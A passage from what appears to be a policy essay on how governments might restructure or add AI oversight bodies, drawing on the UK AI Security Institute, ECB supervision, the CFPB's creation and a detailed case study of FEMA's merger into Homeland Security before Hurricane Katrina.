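Hogarth's preferred measure, total years of experience, is flattering because one senior professor can raise it as much as several younger researchers. The later entries, from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, are more convincing. The institute went from an announcement to testing an unreleased model in less than a year, and to published results in a little over a year. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

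Direct access to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, helped a lot. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The taskforce's director had run Sunak's domestic private office, and Sunak's own adviser on AI, Henry de Zoete, led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*. At a meeting in May 2023, Sunak personally asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for early access to their models, and all three agreed. A junior official would probably have waited longer for an answer. The institute also had £100 million, about ten times as much as its American counterpart.

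The taskforce had less freedom in hiring than its reputation as a "start-up inside government" suggests, because it followed the usual Treasury spending controls and departmental rules on conflicts of interest. But it was flexible about how people could join. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept a professorship at Oxford, and the founders of one nonprofit came on loan. Other organizations, including ARC Evals (later METR), did some of the work. Still, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest part of building the taskforce. Even in 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 a year, and many had turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

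Finally, the taskforce had no existing units to merge, so there were no pay scales to align or computer systems to combine, and nobody had to reapply for a job. The equality commission, which did replace older bodies, had opened well short of staff. The department had one specialist, so it could hardly have lost more than one person's work in the transition.

The taskforce also needed no act of Parliament, which let it start quickly but left it without legal powers, so it had to negotiate for everything, as the dispute over model weights showed. TIME concluded in 2025 that the institute had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer. The taskforce is therefore good evidence that a government can build a testing team in under a year, but weak evidence that it could build a regulator as quickly. *Paths to an AI Agency*, Kelly's student project on how American agencies began, found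 that small agencies with a specific job are easier to create than large ones, but most of the agencies Kelly studied came from combining existing units.

The National Cyber Security Centre, another British body, is a closer test of whether a newly restructured organization can cope with an emergency. The government formed it largely from existing units, and it opened in October 2016. Seven months later, the WannaCry attack locked computers across the National Health Service and in about 100 countries. According to the Chatham House study, the centre's technical reputation let it coordinate the response despite being so new. But some hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the attack from spreading.

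### Haste, hidden aims and starved agencies

The most serious objection is that a law written in a hurry may give an oversight body a bad design that is then hard to change. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises often produce "governance of some kind" but don't reliably produce good governance. The theory of policy windows strengthens this objection, because if Congress can pass a major AI law only once in several years, it may also have to wait several years to correct one. People who urge Congress to act now because windows are rare therefore cannot easily argue that it can fix mistakes later.

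The usual reply is to prepare the design before the crisis, as the cybersecurity commission did. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaty texts, agree on limits and set clear conditions for using emergency powers. Congress could also write the regulator's powers into law and leave the technical details to rules that the regulator can revise. That would keep today's tests out of the statute, but it would not help if Congress had put the regulator in the wrong department or given it the wrong job. Chatham House's study of the 2008 financial crisis found that the response worked partly because central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and authority to act, and that reforms after a crisis work best when they build on such institutions. This supports creating AI institutions before a crisis rather than starting from scratch during one.

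A crisis also gives politicians a chance to pursue aims that have little to do with it. Kingdon expected this, since people with a favorite proposal wait for a problem they can attach it to. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and built it largely from surveillance proposals that had previously lacked political support. Political aims also shaped the homeland security reorganization that followed the attacks. Gabsherm argues that safety advocates should prepare as thoroughly as everyone else, because someone will have a draft ready when the opportunity comes. This is sensible advice for advocates but less reassuring for others, because Gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, and the best-prepared draft may well come from the industry.

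Companies can also gain influence over a regulator after it opens, which political scientists call capture. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because most people with the right skills have worked in the industry or invested in it. Hogarth, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. The British government also has reason to avoid angering AI companies because it wants their investment. But leaving an existing body alone does not protect it from capture, since a tester that needs a company's permission to see a model already depends on that company. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence.

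Congress can also create a body by law and later stop funding it. It founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent technical advice, and ended the office's funding in 1995. A statute protects a body's powers better than it protects the body's budget. An essay in Asterisk suggests spreading oversight out so that less depends on any one agency. Under one bill that the essay supports, a whistleblower at an AI company could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days. The essay notes that spreading authority could also slow down a later government that had good reasons to act quickly.

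## The case for adding capacity before replacing anything

A government can have both its old oversight body and a new one for a while, although opponents and supporters of restructuring often argue as if it had to choose. It first strengthens the existing body, then gives any missing powers to a new body alongside it, and moves or merges staff only after the new body has shown that it works.

In the United States, Congress could start with the US AI center. A bill from Republican Jay Obernolte would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call. Congress could then create a regulator that can demand models and block releases, and that relies on the center's test results until it has its own testers. Any decision about moving the center would come after that. Sitaraman and Eyre suggested a similar sequence in 2023 for technical expertise across the federal government.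 The president would create a small AI service by executive order, and Congress would later set up a larger agency to coordinate all the government's technology offices.

If this works, almost nothing is lost in the transition. But the government has to pay for two bodies and, harder still, find specialists for both.

### Radical optionality

The fullest argument for building capacity first comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. They start from four assumptions:

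1. Within ten years, AI could bring about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Some proponents of adding capacity first conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate later. A government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late.

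For the United States, their first step in testing is to write the center into law, fund it and widen its mandate. They also want developers to report safety information to the government, which they think would be a light burden. A reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Audits would come later. They want legal protection for whistleblowers, better security at AI companies, and more government experts than today's rules require, so that there are enough when something goes wrong.

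Winter and Bullock likewise think Congress should override state AI laws only once it has settled on a federal approach. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing these laws for up to ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparations, because even a 5% chance of helping with so large a change would justify the cost. Their argument is persuasive about money but less so about legislators' time. As they point out, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If it strengthened the center, many members might feel that they had dealt with AI, and it could be years before they created a regulator with real powers.

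They also wrote in April 2026, before that summer's containment failures. They accept that preparation may stop being enough once serious dangers appear. Someone who thinks this has already happened can follow their advice on capacity without holding off on regulation.

### Dual running

In October 2013 the European Union gave the European Central Bank the job of supervising the euro area's largest banks, starting on 4 November 2014. National supervisors stayed in charge for that year while the central bank prepared. The central bank could demand information about the banks and examine their balance sheets. After notifying a bank and its national supervisor, it could also start the work of supervision, but it could not yet make supervisory decisions. National supervisors had to give it a report on each bank's history and risks. Every three months, the central bank reported on its progress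 to the EU's political institutions.

An AI body could prepare in much the same way:

1. The old body keeps its staff, its powers and its agreements with developers.
2. The new body tests some of the same models, but cannot act on the results.
3. Outside experts compare the two sets of results against a standard that the government chose beforehand.
4. The old body hands over its powers once the new one meets the standard.

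Britain's financial regulator did something similar when it tried out its successors' structure internally before splitting in 2013.

Keeping the US AI center open for an extra year would cost about $10 million at its present budget. Developers would have to put up with two teams of testers, which they may resist if access is voluntary. But the main risk is that the new body hires its staff from the old one. The imaginary testing unit from earlier could test eight models a year, and a merger cut that to five. Dual running would keep it at eight, but if a quarter of its testers left for the new body, it would test only six, one more than after the merger.

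Someone also has to judge when the new body is ready. The European Central Bank could postpone its own start if its progress reports showed that it was not ready, and the regulation set no final deadline. A new body could be tempted to declare itself ready too early if it wants power, or to keep asking for more time if it fears blame, so it would be better to have someone else decide.

### A fixed transfer date

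After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it work that had belonged to seven other agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Treasury secretary had 60 days from July 21, 2010 to choose a single date for the transfer, between 180 days and 12 months after the law passed. The secretary could extend the limit to 18 months, but only after explaining to Congress why the delay was necessary and what the government would do in the meantime. The secretary chose July 21, 2011, the latest date allowed without an extension.

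A fixed date tells staff and companies who is in charge on any given day. It does not by itself settle what happens to old rules and open cases, so the U.S. Code dealt with those separately:

- Lawsuits continued, with the bureau taking the old agency's place.
- Old orders and agreements stayed in force. In most cases the agency that had issued them went on enforcing them.
- Rules that an old agency had proposed but not finished became the bureau's proposals.
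- The bureau had to publish a list of the inherited rules and orders it would enforce.

Provisions like these prevent most of the legal gaps that would let a company refuse an inspection after a restructuring, and they require little beyond drafting time. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Treasury also provided the bureau's administrative services during its first year, so the new staff did not have to build everything at once.

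The bureau opened on time but without a director. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, it could not use its new powers, such as supervising certain nonbank lenders, until it had one. The Treasury secretary could use the powers transferred from the old agencies but apparently not the new ones, though the Service considered this open to debate. President Obama appointed a director during a Senate recess in January 2012, almost six months after the transfer date.

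An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. The US AI center's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. If a law allowed only a Senate-confirmed director to block a dangerous model, the regulator might open with nobody able to block one. Congress could avoid this by giving an acting head the full powers of the office.

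### Retention pay and special hiring authority

Retention pay works best when it goes to a few people. Managers identify the staff whose departure would stop an important kind of testing and offer them a bonus if they stay until, say, six months after the transfer. A 25% bonus for ten people earning $200,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, or 5% of the US AI center's budget.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tried something much broader. It paid some groups of staff 10% extra because of their duties and individuals with unusual skills 20% to 25% extra, according to MeriTalk. It spent more than $138 million on these bonuses between 2020 and 2024. The department's inspector general found that the agency had not targeted the money narrowly and had paid people without special skills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog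 Finds* (2025). The agency also kept no records of who had received the bonuses, so the auditors could not fully trace the money, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*.

Even in a well-run scheme, a 25% bonus closes little of the gap with private AI pay. It may still persuade someone to stay if they like the job but dread the reorganization.

A special hiring authority helps an agency hire replacements by letting it skip the usual competitive procedures and sometimes set its own pay. Sitaraman and Eyre describe how the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that repairs government systems, used one to hire people for two years, with the option of two more. It had 215 staff by January 2022. But the four-year limit means an agency regularly loses the people who know its work best.

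### Specialists on call

Some experts will never take a permanent government job but would help in an emergency. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, proposed a national AI reserve corps in a report called *Building AI Surge Capacity*. It would work like this:

1. Federal agencies list the AI security experts they already have, including their clearances, to see who is missing.
2. A program office recruits the missing specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits.
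3. The office gets them security clearances in advance. The highest clearances can take more than a year.
4. The specialists keep their normal jobs and train with the agencies, perhaps twice a year.
5. In a crisis, the office calls them up. They can serve for up to 130 days a year as "special government employees", who face somewhat looser rules on conflicts of interest.

LawAI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of AI experts on staff at competitive salaries. Reservists would cost far less because the government would pay them mainly when it needed them, though it would still have to fund training and administration. Without preparation, even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months.

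Standby contracts are a cheaper alternative. The government agrees on terms with several companies beforehand and orders work when a crisis begins. Setting up such a contract takes months, but an order under an existing one takes a few weeks, or at most a month or two. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already buys disaster supplies and services this way.

The proposal could fail just when the government needs it. A company in the middle of an AI crisis will want to keep its best people. If its own model caused the crisis, it may want to send them for the wrong reasons. Many experts own stock in AI companies and would not sell it for a few weeks of public service. Many others are not US citizens and so cannot get security clearances. Former officials also told LawAI that civilian reservists who have not trained together tend to get confused about who is in command.

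Reservists also cannot replace an oversight body. LawAI designed the corps for crises that have already begun, so someone else has to do the routine testing that might prevent one. Federal guidance requires agencies to have enough in-house expertise to judge contractors' advice. A government that closed its testing unit and relied on a reserve would have nobody to judge such advice.

### Emergency powers and capability triggers

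A law can give a new body emergency powers at once and leave the routine rules for later. Under an exception in the European regulation, the euro area's rescue fund could unanimously ask the European Central Bank to take over a troubled bank's supervision immediately if the fund was going to put money directly into that bank. An AI regulator could similarly have the power from its first day to stop a dangerous release, while it spent a year or two writing rules on testing. Some current US bills provide for emergency orders.

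The regulator would still need evidence to justify an order, so at first it would have to borrow testers from the old body. The more serious risk is abuse. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposal, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. In their view, officials appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency the government might need to take the same steps, such as forcing a company to change its model. Narrow conditions, such as the European requirement of a unanimous request about one specific bank, make abuse less likely but also slow the response.

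Congress could pass strict rules now that take effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. For example, developers might need approval to release a model once tests showed it could help novices build biological weapons. Legislators may find this easier to accept because it costs companies little until the danger is real, and the regulator would not have to wait for another moment when Congress was willing to act.

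But the trigger can go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would not have covered it, and changing the threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power, and that legislators had probably added the fixed threshold to reassure start-ups.

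Measuring capability directly would avoid some of this, but the measurements are noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show whether the model's time horizon was above or below 24 hours. If a law applied only to models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, the developer of such a model could reasonably argue that it had not reached the threshold. The measurement also requires a competent tester with access to unreleased models, so capability triggers make it more important to protect existing testers.

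### Problems with having two bodies

When two bodies share a job, each can assume that the other is doing it. The Commerce Department and the White House have managed the US AI center together since spring 2026, and by October a White House official was complaining about coordination problems, according to the report that Reuters relayed. The official had an interest in the outcome, since the White House wanted some of the center's staff. Still, the problem is plausible, and the best answer is to let both bodies test but only one decide. In Europe, national supervisors made the decisions until a known date, when the European Central Bank took over.

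Temporary arrangements also tend to last, especially where ending them requires another act of Congress. Congress can reduce this risk by putting the final transfer in the original law, as it did with the consumer bureau's 18-month limit. A law can also make a temporary power expire unless Congress renews it. LawAI notes that expiry dates complicate planning. They could also deter specialists who do not want a job that may end. Keeping two bodies that both work well would be wasteful but not dangerous, and a government might reasonably prefer that to a forced merger.

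A developer with two overseers may also favor the more lenient one. This is called regulatory arbitrage, and the European Union wrote its bank supervision rules partly to prevent it. A law can assign each developer to one body and require the two bodies to share what they find, but this doesn't work while testing is voluntary, because a developer can refuse both. That is a reason to create legal powers early, even if the testers stay where they are.

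The hardest problem is that the old body may resist its successor. Leicht argued in September 2026 that several parts of the US government were competing to run AI policy, and that a losing department might be reluctant to give up its experts. The consumer bureau's founding law required the bureau and the old agencies to choose together which staff would move. This gives the old body a reason to cooperate, but also a chance to keep its best people.

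Leicht would avoid the fight by adding capacity outside government. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR would investigate incidents, keep a few people inside the leading AI companies, and work for whichever department won. The White House could start this without a new law by telling companies it expected them to cooperate. Evaluators who work so closely with companies may become too friendly with them. Leicht thinks a government mandate would let the evaluators be tougher, but accepts that officials would still have to oversee them. So this plan also needs some experts in government, and Leicht concedes that there are not yet enough capable evaluators to do the whole job.

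### Where the three positions disagree

Five disagreements explain most of the difference between leaving a body alone, restructuring it now and adding capacity beside it.

1. **Whether restructuring itself causes failure.** People who want to wait blame reorganization for much of the trouble that follows it. People who want to restructure now tend to blame the problems that prompted the reorganization. If they are right, dual running is mostly an unnecessary expense.
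2. **Whether the benefits repay the loss.** A body that can compel developers to cooperate may be worth a bad year, but a new name or a different department probably is not. Those who would add capacity first think a government can often get the same benefits without the bad year.
3. **Whether an emergency is a worse time than afterwards.** An overseer's attention matters most in an emergency, but Congress may pass a strong law only then. One compromise is to pass the law during the emergency and move the staff later. This helps only if a calmer time comes.
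4. **How much present AI bodies have to lose.** Britain's institute has more to lose than the leaderless US AI center, so it would be consistent to oppose restructuring in London and support it in Washington.
5. **Whether a new body can be ready in time.** Britain built a testing team in under a year, but without legal powers. The US consumer bureau waited a year for its inherited powers and almost a year and a half for its new ones. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about thirtyfold in a year and a half.

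## The Department of Homeland Security and the failure after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic supplies for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). FEMA, which coordinates federal help when a disaster overwhelms the states, responded slowly and often chaotically. Two and a half years earlier, the government had merged FEMA and 21 other agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security, and many people blamed the merger.

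They were probably partly right, since the merger weakened FEMA in several ways. But FEMA had failed in 1992, when it was independent, and the Coast Guard went through the same merger and did very well in Katrina. FEMA provides disaster relief and doesn't oversee companies, so it is an imperfect model for an AI oversight body. Still, several official inquiries studied its failure in detail, which makes it a good case for asking whether restructuring itself causes failure.

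### How the department came about

In March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency with FEMA at its core. In October 2001, President George W. Bush instead set up a much smaller Office of Homeland Security in the White House, with about fifty professionals under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. The administration told Congress that Ridge already had enough authority. According to the Wilson Center, Bush's budget director argued that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would be running the war on terrorism.

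Many members of Congress wanted a department partly because they could then confirm its head and control its budget. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create one, and in mid-2002 Bush gave in and proposed an even larger department. According to Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official cited in *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006), the White House expected the department to be unmanageable, but Congress was going to create it anyway, and Bush did not want the law named after Lieberman, who had been the Democratic candidate for vice president.

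The Homeland Security Act became law on November 25, 2002, and FEMA joined the department on March 1, 2003. The merger brought together about 180,000 employees and 650 separate computer systems. According to Perrow, the department started in the basement of a Navy building, and some offices had no telephones for weeks. Ridge and a few top assistants testified before congressional committees 160 times in the first year.

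The administration announced that 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office would move to the department, but only 22 did. Most of the others stayed at the FBI, which had higher status and steadier funding. AI testers might also stay behind if the government tried to move them to another agency.

### What the merger changed for FEMA

After the merger, FEMA's director no longer reported directly to the president. GAO had recommended after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that one person answering directly to the president should lead the response to any catastrophe. In 1996, President Clinton gave FEMA's director cabinet rank, and with it a direct reporting line. Jenkins (2006) told a House committee in *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, testimony on behalf of GAO, that the merger then put the secretary of homeland security between FEMA's director and the president.

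The lack of a formal reporting line to the White House may have mattered less than it seems. Michael Brown, FEMA's director during Katrina, testified that he had repeatedly warned White House officials that the agency could not handle a catastrophe. If so, his warnings reached the White House anyway and achieved little.

The confusion in the field was more serious, because two officials represented the federal government there:

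- The secretary of homeland security appointed a "principal federal official" to oversee and coordinate the response.
- FEMA's director appointed a "federal coordinating officer", who could assign work to other federal agencies.

Anyone who needed federal help had reason to wonder which official was in charge. The later inquiries identified this problem but disagreed about the remedy. The White House wanted to give the secretary's representative more authority, while the Senate committee wanted to abolish that post for disasters declared under the main federal disaster law.

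The secretary's own staff, not FEMA, wrote the plan that created the post of secretary's representative. The 2002 act required FEMA to combine the government's emergency plans into one. The department instead gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, best known for screening airline passengers, which relied on a contractor. When some emergency workers objected to the draft, the secretary's staff took over and added the new post in their version, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee.

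The merger also separated preparedness (the planning, training and practice that happen before a disaster) from response. One of the main reasons for creating FEMA in 1979 was to keep the two close together. The 2002 act gave preparation for terrorism to a different office in the department. In January 2004 Ridge moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants there too. Brown had warned that this could lead to an "ineffective and uncoordinated response".

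The grants favored equipment for responding to terrorist attacks. New Orleans's director of homeland security asked for inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, but did not get them. Federal officials said that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also help in an attack. In July 2005, GAO found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities the department wanted local responders to have would be useful in both attacks and natural disasters. The rules may have been more flexible than local officials thought.

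In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced a plan to take away FEMA's remaining preparedness work. The plan can't have contributed much to the failure after Katrina struck in August, because outside experts were still discussing it as a proposal in September and December.

FEMA was also short of staff. It had about 2,500 permanent employees, and 15% to 20% of its posts had been vacant for several years, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report. Many of its most experienced managers had left. One senior official said the shortages had kept FEMA from finishing its operating plan for the 2005 hurricane season. Not all of the vacancies came from the merger, however.

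Officials disagreed about how much money the merger cost FEMA. Brown testified that the department had taken $77.9 million over three years, which cut one of FEMA's main budgets by 14.8%. The department's chief financial officer acknowledged taking $25 million, and its deputy secretary said the charges paid for shared services such as copier maintenance. Brown had an obvious reason to blame the department, but FEMA's acting chief operating officer also said the charges left the agency unable to fill vacant posts. The department also rejected FEMA's request for $100 million to plan for catastrophes.

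### Would FEMA have failed anyway?

In August 1992, when FEMA was independent, Hurricane Andrew devastated much of South Florida. The National Academy of Public Administration studied the response and called FEMA "a patient in triage". It said the government should take more drastic steps, such as abolishing the agency, if the most important reforms proved impossible.

Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, traces FEMA's failure after Hurricane Andrew to a change of priorities much like the one before Katrina. Under President Reagan, FEMA spent heavily on preparing for nuclear war, including on an advanced communications network. The network was top secret, so FEMA's own disaster staff could not use it and had to buy walkie-talkies from Radio Shack when Andrew hit. FEMA was not yet part of a larger department, so evidently an agency can neglect its main job without being absorbed into one.

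FEMA then recovered without being moved elsewhere in the government. Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, as director, and Witt reorganized the agency internally. By March 1994 the Academy was calling Witt's appointment the best thing that had happened to FEMA. The director did not receive cabinet rank until two years later, so the direct line to the president cannot explain how the recovery began. According to a Hoover Institution article, Congress had told FEMA to improve or be abolished. The threat of restructuring may have helped FEMA more than restructuring would have.

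| Disaster or period | FEMA's position | FEMA's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Independent | Poor |
| Under Witt, from 1993 | Independent, with cabinet rank from 1996 | Good |
| Four Florida hurricanes, 2004 | In the department | Mostly good |
| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | In the department | Poor |
| Hurricane Rita, September 2005 | In the department | Much better, according to GAO |

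FEMA's response to the Florida hurricanes is some of the best evidence against blaming the merger. FEMA had been in the department for well over a year by then, and Illinois Times reported that Florida officials mostly praised its quick response. But these storms were less severe than Katrina, and Perrow suggests that FEMA may have given Florida more attention because the state mattered politically to Bush.

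Dave Liebersbach, who headed the national association of state emergency managers, offered another explanation in April 2005, four months before Katrina. He told a House subcommittee that the good response in Florida had depended on programs from earlier years, and that if the government kept neglecting them, FEMA would fail a similar test five years later. On this account, an agency can do well for a while on old plans and training, even as a reorganization weakens it. That would make transition loss hard to detect in time. Anyone judging the merger by FEMA's work in Florida would have thought it was going fairly well.

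FEMA itself noticed weaknesses that year. In January 2005 it began work in seven areas, including logistics and emergency staffing, but it needed the White House budget office to approve the money. Revised proposals for four of the seven were due on August 26, three days before Katrina struck.

Katrina might have overwhelmed even a strong agency. It devastated 90,000 square miles, about the size of the United Kingdom. The House committee found that FEMA's response was in some respects larger than ever before and might have been enough for a smaller disaster. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many criticisms of FEMA were unfounded, though it agreed that the country was not ready for a catastrophe.

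Perrow finds this persuasive but thinks the size of the storm cannot explain everything. According to Perrow, local officials begged FEMA for help, but FEMA would not send it because the officials had no working fax machines to send the required forms. Perrow suspects that demoralized staff were following rules to protect their careers, but knows of no research that confirms it. The Antwerp researchers later described a similar rigidity in bodies that governments had restructured repeatedly.

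FEMA's leadership was also a problem, but the merger did not cause it. Brown had little or no experience in emergency management before joining FEMA as its chief lawyer in February 2001, two years before the merger. Almost everyone else in his front office lacked such experience too. Bush could have chosen the same people to run an independent FEMA. Also in early 2001, the administration announced it would end a program that paid to make homes and schools safer in disasters. At least part of FEMA's decline therefore began before the department existed.

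In the May 2006 testimony, Jenkins told Congress that experienced leaders, clear roles, adequate resources and realistic exercises might matter more than where FEMA sat in the government. Jenkins pointed out that the response to Hurricane Rita was much better than the response to Katrina, though FEMA was still in the same department. But Perrow notes that Rita was an easier test, because it missed the major cities, people were more ready to leave, and troops had already mobilized for Katrina.

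GAO's argument contains a tension, because FEMA's position affected some of the things that GAO thought mattered more. Jenkins said that the merger seemed to have made it less clear who was responsible for what, and that the government should reconsider separating preparedness from response. If clear roles are essential and the merger blurred them, then the merger did harm.

But GAO was advising Congress on whether to move FEMA again, and its argument makes sense for that decision. Making FEMA independent would not have brought back its experienced managers or finished its plans, and it would have disrupted the agency again just before another hurricane season.

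Merging FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security probably made a bad response to Katrina worse. The merger led fairly directly to overlapping command and the loss of preparedness work, but not to the poor choice of leaders. Even good leaders would have struggled with a storm that large. Nobody can say how much better an independent FEMA would have done.

### The Coast Guard in the same department

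Joining the Department of Homeland Security did not ruin every agency. In New Orleans, the Coast Guard alone rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded by the flood, according to Cuéllar's *Running Aground* (2007). GAO's *Catastrophic Disasters* (2006) lists it among the groups whose efforts saved thousands of lives.

The merger affected the Coast Guard and FEMA very differently. The Coast Guard had about 43,000 employees and its own boats and aircraft, and it kept its existing responsibilities. FEMA was much smaller, and the department moved some of FEMA's work elsewhere. FEMA also depended far more on other organizations, because it has to persuade and coordinate states, cities and other federal agencies, while a Coast Guard crew can lift people off a roof whoever the secretary is. An AI testing unit is closer to FEMA in both its size and its dependence on others.

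The Coast Guard's rescues also drew attention away from a decline in its other work. Compared with the period before September 2001, its crews spent a third fewer hours protecting fish and other marine life, 43% fewer enforcing safety rules and 64% fewer protecting the environment. Cuéllar presents these figures as a warning about the department, but the Coast Guard was already reporting them as it joined, so the decline mainly reflects the new security work that followed the attacks.

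Its spending on environmental protection is somewhat better evidence, because it covers the first years in the department. That spending fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Cuéllar argues that the department strengthened and entrenched a shift that had already begun, which seems more plausible than blaming the merger for the whole decline. An AI body that moved into a security agency could similarly do more testing for cyberattacks and weapons and give less attention to everything else.

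### Political aims in a crisis

Cohen, Cuellar and Weingast, in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that the merger displaced other work partly because the White House wanted it to. In their theory, politicians fight over the structure of agencies because structure affects how agencies use their powers. A crisis makes large changes easier by weakening the interest groups that usually resist them, and politicians can then pursue unrelated aims in the same bill. Cohen and colleagues think it worked like this in 2002:

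1. Agencies such as the Coast Guard had long-standing domestic duties, which the authors call "legacy mandates".
2. The president moved these agencies into a security department and gave them security duties as well.
3. The president promised that the reorganization would not require extra money.
4. The agencies therefore had to take staff and money from their older duties.
5. This weakened domestic regulation without any need for Congress to repeal it.

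Suppose an agency spends its whole budget of $100 million on ship safety. If the president gives it port security duties that cost $30 million and leaves its budget unchanged, it has only $70 million left for ship safety. The ship safety law has not changed, but the agency can enforce less of it.

Cohen and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that the White House had a political motive for the merger. Bush's plan went far beyond any other existing proposal, and the White House pressed for it although some of its own aides had warned that so large a merger could harm security. Legislators and agency employees saw at the time that the merger threatened the agencies' older duties. The White House was even willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which Cohen and colleagues think makes little sense unless it wanted to influence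 those agencies' other work.

This is suggestive, but there are more innocent explanations. The White House may have considered every agency with some connection to security, and a promise not to spend more is not unusual. Clarke's story about Lieberman could also explain why Bush wanted his own bill. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show how far Bush and his advisers set out to weaken domestic programs.

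But new duties without new money leave less for old ones, whatever anyone's motives. According to the department's own figures, which Cuéllar cites, the share of its resources going to work outside homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006. Its budget was nearly flat over those years, apart from emergency funding. Anyone reading a bill to reorganize AI oversight should therefore check whether it pays for the new duties and protects the budget for existing tests.

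Perrow, a sociologist who studied organizations and disasters, thinks Congress gained more from the reorganization than the president did. Before the merger, 88 congressional committees and subcommittees had some responsibility for fighting terrorism, and the main ones kept much of their power over the agencies that moved. Congress also spread security money widely, under a formula that favored small states. Wyoming received $61 per person and New York $25, although terrorists had repeatedly targeted New York. The number of lobbyists who listed "homeland", "security" or "terror" in their registrations rose from 157 at the start of 2002 to 569 in April 2003.

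Perrow would have left the agencies where they were and had a strong White House office make them share information. In Perrow's view, the improvements in border and airline security did not require a merger. This is an early version of the argument for adding capacity without dismantling what exists. But the White House office had already run for most of a year and achieved little. Perrow blames Bush's lack of interest, which may be fair, but an arrangement that depends on the president's interest is fragile.

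The merger may have reduced one kind of political favoritism. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, found that states with members on the committees that oversaw FEMA received more disaster money before the merger, but not after it. States that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations.

### Reorganizing FEMA again

In 2003 GAO put the creation of the department on its high-risk list, which covers the parts of the federal government with the most serious problems. GAO kept the full entry until 2013, when it decided that the department had made enough progress in combining its agencies and narrowed the entry to management functions such as finance and technology. By that measure, the integration took about ten years. Several of the agencies were already on the list when they joined, so some of the trouble was older than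 the department.

A merger this large may take more than ten years to work well. Weitz (2006), in *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina*, notes that Congress established the Defense Department in 1949, but the military services did not cooperate well in operations until after another reform in 1986. Weitz argues from this that it was too early to judge the Department of Homeland Security in 2006. The same history is an equally good argument against starting such a merger when you need results within a year or two.

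Katrina brought demands to restructure FEMA again. In April 2006 the Senate committee investigating the failure recommended abolishing the agency and rebuilding it, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Senate Panel Advises Scrapping, Then Rebuilding, FEMA* (2006) reported. The committee wanted the new organization to stay in the Department of Homeland Security but to combine preparedness and response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* opposed combining them, arguing that response would take all the money and "preparedness never gets done".

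On May 25, 2006, a week before hurricane season began, the department issued changes to the national plan that were meant to clarify who was in charge. In September, more than halfway through the season, it still had not published the final version of a supplement on catastrophes, which other agencies needed to finish their own plans.

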